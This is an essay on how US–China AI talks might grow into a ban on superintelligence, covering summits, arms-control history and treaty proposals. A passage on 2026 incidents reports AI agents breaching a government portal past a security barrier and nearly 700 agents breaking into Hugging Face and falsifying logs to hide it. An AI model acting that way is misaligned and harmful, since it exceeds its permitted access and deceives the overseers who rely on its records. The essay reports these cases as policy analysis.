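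Finally, leaders set deadlines for officials by scheduling meetings. Bessent and He negotiated for two days in Malaysia just before the Busan meeting, and Xi opened that meeting by accepting what they had settled, as Bessent recalls in Fox Business' *Treasury Secretary says Trump, Xi discussed 'bigger picture ideas'*. In September, Bessent worked on the incident channel the weekend before Xi's visit. Neither government wanted its leader to leave empty-handed. But deadlines also lead officials to favor what they can finish in time, such as a hotline, which takes far less work than a system of inspections.

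### Reagan and Gorbachev

The best-known case of two leaders going further than their officials is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's meeting in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. The United States and the Soviet Union then had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons between them. A year earlier, in Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev had declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", the sentence Trump, Xi and Putin repeated in Shenzhen.

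Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik to prepare for a later summit, but over two days they discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles and then all nuclear weapons. No negotiator on either side could have proposed that on his own authority. During the night between the two days, the leaders' military and diplomatic advisers narrowed several old disagreements about how many weapons each side should keep.

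The talks failed over missile defence. Gorbachev wanted research on Reagan's planned system, the Strategic Defense Initiative, confined to the laboratory for ten years, and he made every other agreement depend on it. Reagan refused, and the two leaders went home with nothing signed. Some of America's allies were relieved. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, was alarmed that Reagan, without consulting her, had come so close to giving up weapons her country relied on.

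In February 1987, Gorbachev separated the issue of intermediate-range missiles in Europe from missile defence. This was the reverse of issue linkage, since the link had blocked a deal that both sides wanted. Officials spent the rest of the year on the details, including inspections. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington in December 1987, and the Senate approved it the following May by 93 votes to 5. The two countries then destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

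The comparison supports the idea that a ban could begin with the two leaders. Reagan had spent his career attacking the Soviet Union, which made it hard for opponents to accuse him of being soft on it, and Trump might have a similar advantage with China. Reykjavik also shows that a failed summit can be useful, because each side learned what the other might give up and Gorbachev learned which demand Reagan would not meet.

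But Reagan and Gorbachev had much more to build on. American and Soviet officials had been negotiating about these missiles since 1981, apart from a break of more than a year after Moscow walked out. When Gorbachev dropped his condition, negotiators already had draft texts. Both countries also knew which weapons they would destroy and could count them. For ASI, Washington and Beijing have no draft, no agreed definition and no team of inspectors, and since Trump returned to office they have held only one round of talks that both confirm.

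The two pairs of leaders also differ in their aims. Reagan and Gorbachev had each said publicly that he wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi have both said that AI should stay under control, but neither has said he wants to stop any part of its development, so they would bring no comparable shared goal to a private conversation in Shenzhen or Miami.

Time would be short even if they did share it. The Senate approved the missile treaty about nineteen months after Reykjavik. If Trump and Xi had a comparable breakthrough in December 2026 and their officials worked equally fast, the Senate would vote in the summer of 2028, during a presidential election campaign. That schedule assumes they could make up for several years of missing preparation.

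### How much rests on two men?

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". An arrangement that depends on these two leaders is weak because Trump leaves office in January 2029 and a ban might have to last for decades. Events neither man controls could also damage the relationship before then. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that domestic politics could disrupt it, and he mentioned the risk of renewed anti-China feeling in Washington.

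Personal agreements are also easy to misremember. The two men had an hour together in Shenzhen and raised Iran, energy, farm exports, drugs, migration, Taiwan and AI. Even if AI took up a quarter of the meeting, they had fifteen minutes for it, including interpretation. That is enough time to approve a text that officials have already agreed, but not to work out which military decisions need a human. Bessent's announcement the next day had no text behind it, which suggests that nobody had worked this out beforehand.

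Trump and Xi could make some decisions related to a ban without anyone else's approval. They could start formal negotiations, order their intelligence agencies to share evidence of dangerous AI behaviour, or forbid their armed forces from trying to build ASI. Xi could probably also tell Chinese companies to stop large training runs. Trump has less power over private companies. If he and Xi announced a halt on the same day, he might be unable to enforce it without Congress.

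### A dialogue run by economic officials

Bessent leads the administration's relations with China. He Lifeng is China's lead person for economic and trade affairs (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative*, 2025). The AI dialogue is therefore part of the trade talks, alongside tariffs and farm purchases.

This has advantages. Bessent and He have direct access to their leaders and long experience of dealing with each other. Five weeks after Busan they held a video call on carrying out what the leaders had agreed, whereas the 2024 Geneva talks, run by diplomats and national security officials, had no follow-up. They also negotiate over tariffs and minerals, which would help if AI concessions ever had to be exchanged for either.

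The disadvantages would grow as the talks became more serious. Treasury and trade officials have no special knowledge of how an AI system might escape control or how to inspect a data centre. They also have no authority over the military, so the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions doesn't clearly belong in their dialogue. Defence officials would have to define a "major" operation, and it might be better to do that as part of the work on military crisis communications.

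A trade dispute could also stop the AI talks, although the November chip rule did not. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the officials responsible for AI will also be handling the tariff dispute.

Bessent, who leads the dialogue for Washington, said on CNBC that cyberattacks using AI come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He sees no conflict between this and keeping humans in charge of military operations, and he may be right. But a ban would require American laboratories to stop advancing, and he currently thinks their progress is what keeps the country safe.

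### Do the summits leave anything behind?

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that "reduce the need for presidential intervention in every dispute". Wu Xinbo of Fudan University made a similar point after Shenzhen, saying in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that working teams should now put the leaders' earlier understandings into practice.

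The Board of Trade is a first test of whether that happens. Trump and Xi agreed to create it in May. It formally began operating in late September, held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, and sent its first working group to Beijing ten days later. The two governments took six months to get from a leaders' agreement to an in-person meeting of farm officials, on a subject where both sides wanted results. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks farm trade is an easier way to show progress and build trust than AI or chip controls.

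By that standard, the AI dialogue has done fairly well. Officials held a first round before the leaders had announced it, and they planned a second within about ten weeks. But the dialogue still lacks anything permanent. Neither government has announced a staff, a technical working group or a test of the incident channel, and on 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. If Trump and Xi lost interest, their officials would have very little to carry on.

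Trump and Xi expect to meet again soon. Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The truce will then have less than four weeks left, so tariffs and minerals may take up most of their time unless one of them decides to put the promised guardrails in writing.

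## By what steps could the talks grow into a ban?

Most published proposals for reaching a ban begin with sharing information, which the two governments have agreed to do, and end with limits on AI development, which neither has offered. The proposals differ on whether growing trust, an alarming test result, American pressure or a frightening accident would move governments from the first step to the last. The history of US–Soviet arms control suggests that a frightening event can produce an agreement quickly, but mainly when negotiators have already done much of the work.

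### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues attach a six-stage path to their draft and call it "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They don't say what would move the governments from one stage to the next, so the last column below is an inference from what each stage would need.

| Stage | What the governments would do | What the next stage would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | Issue a joint declaration by the leaders, promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, declare some data on chips, begin research on verification | Agreement on what each side will report |
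| 2. Transparency | Open secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on high-consequence AI systems and data centres, give notice of large training runs | Reports that match each side's own intelligence, and leaders worried enough to accept limits |
| 3. Preparing limits | Negotiate the training limit and the rules on chips and research, test ways of checking chip use | Inspections that work, and approval in both capitals |
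| 4. Ban | Put the full agreement into force | Years of compliance |
| 5. Solving the problems | Work on alignment, misuse, economic upheaval and concentration of power | Agreement that the solutions would work on ASI |
| 6. Safe ASI | Apply the solutions and keep the safety bodies running | |

By November 2026, the United States and China had parts of the first two stages in place. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons is the model for the first stage's pledge on cyberattacks, and the incident channel belongs to the second stage. But the leaders had issued no joint declaration on AI, and neither government had agreed to report its chips or training runs to the other.

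Advance notice of training runs would be a good sign that the talks were heading towards limits, because each government would need new rules requiring companies to announce their runs. A government with that power would already have part of what it needs to stop a run. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even for incidents, each government would first have to make its main AI companies report to it. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

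The third stage is the hardest. The first two don't limit what a company may train, so a government could complete both in good faith and still refuse a ban. In the third, it would have to negotiate the training limit, the chip rules and the research restrictions together.

An intermediate limit might make this easier. The governments could first cap training just above the largest run either country had completed, then lower the cap in steps. The initial cap would disrupt companies little but give inspectors a real limit to check. However, this approach takes time. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that AI chips will spread and that AI will speed up its own development, and some advances could make a ban impossible to monitor.

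### A treaty that waits for the danger

A government that thinks ASI is far away has little reason to stop work now. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposes a conditional treaty to address this. Trump and Xi would sign it now, but it would restrict development only if models came too close to being able to cause global threats. A network of national AI safety institutes, expanded to include China, would judge which models were safe. Governments would use their control over computing power to make developers cooperate.

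Under such a treaty, the two governments' different beliefs about the danger could help them agree. Suppose the United States expects models to reach the danger level in three years and China expects it to take fifteen. China would expect to give up almost nothing for more than a decade, while the United States would expect a halt just in time.

When a model reached the agreed level, the leading country might be months from ASI and would have more reason than ever to dispute that it had done so. The treaty would also postpone only the limits, not the inspections. Inspectors would have to count chips and become familiar with data centres beforehand, so the Chinese army's objections to inspection would arise at the start.

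The safety institutes would also need tests that both governments trusted. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says current tests are at an early stage and largely unstandardised. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed placing independent evaluators with ongoing access to training inside AI laboratories, and setting checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. These measures could provide the warning a conditional treaty needs, but American law does not require them.

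China has no equivalent either, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore develop a dangerous model for its own use without clearly being subject to those rules. Under TC260's framework, developers should check safety during training, but this is only guidance.

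### Liu Chong's response levels

Shortly after the September summit, Liu Chong similarly proposed that the two countries begin with a common language for AI risks. Liu directs research on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자' 美에 제안* (2026), a South Korean report, summarises his plan.

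Liu wants the two sides to agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. The response would strengthen as the risk grew. He prefers this to fixed red lines because he thinks AI is changing too fast for anyone to draw them clearly. Neither country would have to share its core technology, and the arrangement should continue even if their rivalry got worse.

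It matters that someone at this think tank has publicly treated a halt in training as something the two governments could plan for together, even though the minister of state security left loss of control off his own list of AI's dangers. But Liu does not speak for the government, and he proposes a common standard for when to stop, not a promise to stop. He also dislikes fixed thresholds, which suggests he would oppose the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

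Liu's levels might have changed the response to the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were still testing had hacked other organisations. Both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). If the two governments had already agreed on levels, they would have decided beforehand whether such an attack required a pause and what evidence would allow training to resume. The same rule would apply to DeepSeek. Liu's system could become a ban if its highest level required training to stop until both governments agreed to restart it.

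The governments would probably argue first about who should disclose information. Liu wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, because most of their best models are closed. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV similarly demanded in a post that Washington first prove its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly done this. Washington used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Beijing could fairly reply that the federal rules for releasing models are secret.

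### Slower releases and the SALT comparison

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts with a deal among AI companies. Each would wait a minimum time between releases of its most advanced models. The minimum would grow after every release, perhaps by two weeks, until it reached a ceiling such as 12 or 24 weeks. The companies would use the extra time for outside safety tests. If a company outside the deal raced ahead, the others could shorten their waits again.

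The change would be gradual. A company that now releases a model every six weeks would wait eight weeks before the next one, then ten, then twelve. Reaching a gap of 24 weeks would take nine releases and almost three years.

Anyone can check a release date, so this plan could begin without inspectors. The essay also argues that Chinese companies would give up little, since a few weeks is short compared with a lag of several months. However, The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

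The essay compares the plan to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. According to the essay, the Soviet Union was slightly behind in the means of delivering nuclear weapons, so it preferred a freeze, which would preserve a small American lead, to a race it could lose badly.

The history supports this less well than the essay suggests. The 1972 SALT agreement froze the numbers of American and Soviet missile launchers, which left the Soviet Union with more. Washington accepted this partly because it had more bombers and led in fitting several warheads to one missile. Because each side was ahead in something, SALT is weak evidence that China would accept a freeze while it trails in both models and chips.

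SALT also shows how rivals can get round a partial limit. The 1972 agreement did not restrict the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added thousands over the following decade. Companies that delayed their releases could likewise keep training more powerful models and using them internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, were taking part in a test, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them. Release gaps could give companies practice in slowing down together, but a ban would also have to cover training, which would require inspectors.

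### What should the talks cover first?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, advised American officials to ask outright whether China was open to slowing AI development. It suggested five results for the September dialogue:

- an emergency line for AI incidents
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a working group on the pace of development, with a date for its next meeting
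- a declaration that research on alignment and control should be public
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control

By late November, the governments had announced the emergency line and a further round of talks. They had published nothing that matched the other proposals.

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If that is his real reason, asking Beijing would be an easy way to test it. If China said it would consider a pause, Bessent would have to accept talks on one or give another reason for refusing.

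Singer would start with a narrower step, in which the two countries compare how they test models for extreme risks, including how they organise "red teams", the people who try to make a model misbehave. They would not share the prompts that extract dangerous information. He sees an opportunity because the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results were similar to his company's.

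Singer rejects both trading chips for safety promises and any "grand bargain" to end the competition over AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, go further and advise against negotiating at all. They want a modest exchange of technical practice, with export controls and open models off the agenda. Neither proposal is meant to lead to a ban. But a conditional treaty and Liu's levels would both depend on tests that the two countries trusted, so supporters of a ban have good reason to back this work.

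McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, would also confine the talks to safety, but he would combine them with "maximum pressure" to make Beijing want limits. He thinks much tighter export controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects China to value even modest limits on the United States, so his plan would not necessarily produce a ban. His plan, like Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from a lead, depends on Washington accepting limits once it is winning.

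Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gives nearly the opposite advice. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington did not follow this advice in November, when it issued its rule on remote access to chips. The Shenzhen meeting still went ahead, but China showed no new willingness to accept limits.

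### Do small agreements lead to large ones?

George Chen of The Asia Group told The Straits Times that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". VOA reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. But McGuire said in the same report that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

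Supporters of either view can cite what followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a text hotline between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

By the time of the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, had both paused testing for almost three years, and had signed a 1959 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica. McGuire's claim that their nuclear negotiations had achieved nothing substantive before the crisis is therefore too strong. As in the missile talks of the 1980s, officials had already done much of the work when their leaders came to want a deal. This is a good argument for developing inspection methods and draft texts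 before either government wants a ban.

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after they signed the 1963 treaty, by moving them underground. The treaty removed most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and pressure for a complete ban weakened. Governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996, and it is still not in force. The partial ban may have helped to produce other agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the missile limits of 1972, while delaying the complete ban that many campaigners wanted most.

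A small AI agreement is most likely to help if it produces something a ban would need, such as a reporting law, a tested inspection method or a shared definition. An agreement that only reassured the public while training continued could have the same effect as moving nuclear tests underground. The incident channel could do either, depending on whether governments require companies to report to it.

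### Have the events of 2026 frightened anyone enough?

In spring 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos because of security concerns. Singer writes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cited the Mythos release as a reason to open government talks. When Trump and Xi later met in Beijing, they discussed a dialogue. Xiao says they agreed to start one, while The Straits Times says they did not formalise it.

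Incidents with AI agents followed. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) reports that in June, an OpenAI agent collecting health data in Australia met a security barrier, found a way into a government portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. In July, nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done. CCTV also relays a CNN report that the American military prepared to board a merchant ship because a chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material, and that an officer checked the intelligence just in time.

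The response to the Hugging Face attack was quick in some ways. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support international efforts to pace the development of automated AI. Trump and Xi approved the incident channel in September, about two months after the attack, whereas the hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban crisis. The attack wasn't the only cause, because the leaders had already discussed a dialogue in May. Nothing comparable to the test ban has followed.

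One reason may be that John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev feared that their own decisions could kill millions of people within days. Trump and Xi faced no comparable disaster in 2026, and Beijing could treat the incidents as failures by American companies. The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders worry more about a rushed American model than about a Chinese one. If so, the incidents would make them more eager to restrain American laboratories than their own. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

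Some American politicians have reacted more strongly. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban ASI. Her party won both chambers in November, but one member's statement is weak evidence of how the party would vote.

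A worse accident might persuade more people, but it could also start a conflict. Xiao warns that a government with little time or trust could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. McGuire also argues against waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, since that would mean gambling on a disaster. If the disaster were an ASI that nobody could control, people might have no chance to learn from it.

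### Bringing in the rest of the world

Scher and colleagues expect their council to admit other countries that have significant power or leverage over AI. They propose attracting the rest with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using sanctions where benefits fail.

Some American partners would have to take part from the beginning, because inspectors could not track new chips without help from the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory. The Center for American Progress says Washington would want to coordinate with allies before seriously considering joint mechanisms with Beijing. Otherwise, allies could learn from a summit announcement that the United States and China had agreed to restrict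 the allies' industries.

The demands below are judgements about each group's interests, since none of these governments has negotiated over a ban.

| Group | Why it matters | What it might demand | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US allies and partners | Chip supply, skilled developers | Early consultation, council seats, help for chip companies | Lost sales, distrust of a two-power deal |
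| Russia | Nuclear weapons, possible refuge for banned work | A council seat with a veto, relief from sanctions | Force against it would be extremely dangerous |
| Gulf states | Money, energy, large data centres | Guaranteed chips for existing models | Investments that assume better AI |
| Developing countries | Numbers, possible sites for hidden clusters | Cheap access to AI, a real vote | Rules that fix their place behind the leaders |

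Russia would be the hardest to coerce. It is already under heavy Western sanctions, and a strike on a Russian data centre could lead to nuclear war. China, its most important trading partner, would have more influence over it than the United States would. Russia might join in return for equal status, but giving it a veto alongside the other two would make every later decision harder, including the decision to end the ban.

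The Gulf states depend much more on Washington. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large data centres around American chips, which the United States can refuse to supply. Both countries could keep running existing models under a ban, so a guaranteed share of the permitted chips might satisfy them. The MIRI draft's limits on chip production would make that share more valuable but harder to provide.

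Two proposals might partly answer developing countries' fear of being kept behind, though neither would give them a vote. In the second stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, countries would pool resources so that they could benefit from AI without each building a complete programme. Liu wants mature safety tools to become public goods, according to Newspim.

China could make such offers through WAICO, its new AI organisation, while Washington worked through Pax Silica, the Trump administration's international initiative on AI supply chains. Each could bring in its own partners this way. But Xiao notes that some people in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. If the two powers quarrelled, each might pull its whole group out of the ban.

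The MIRI draft would make leaving difficult, which might deter some governments from joining. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The draft's penalties for trying to build ASI would still apply after it left.

A deal between great powers can spread quickly and still leave out capable countries. More than 100 countries signed the 1963 test ban within months, but France and China refused, and China tested its first bomb the following year. China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. The next closest AI developer may be only a couple of years behind, so the United States and China would have to win over the most capable holdouts before halting their own work or very soon afterwards.
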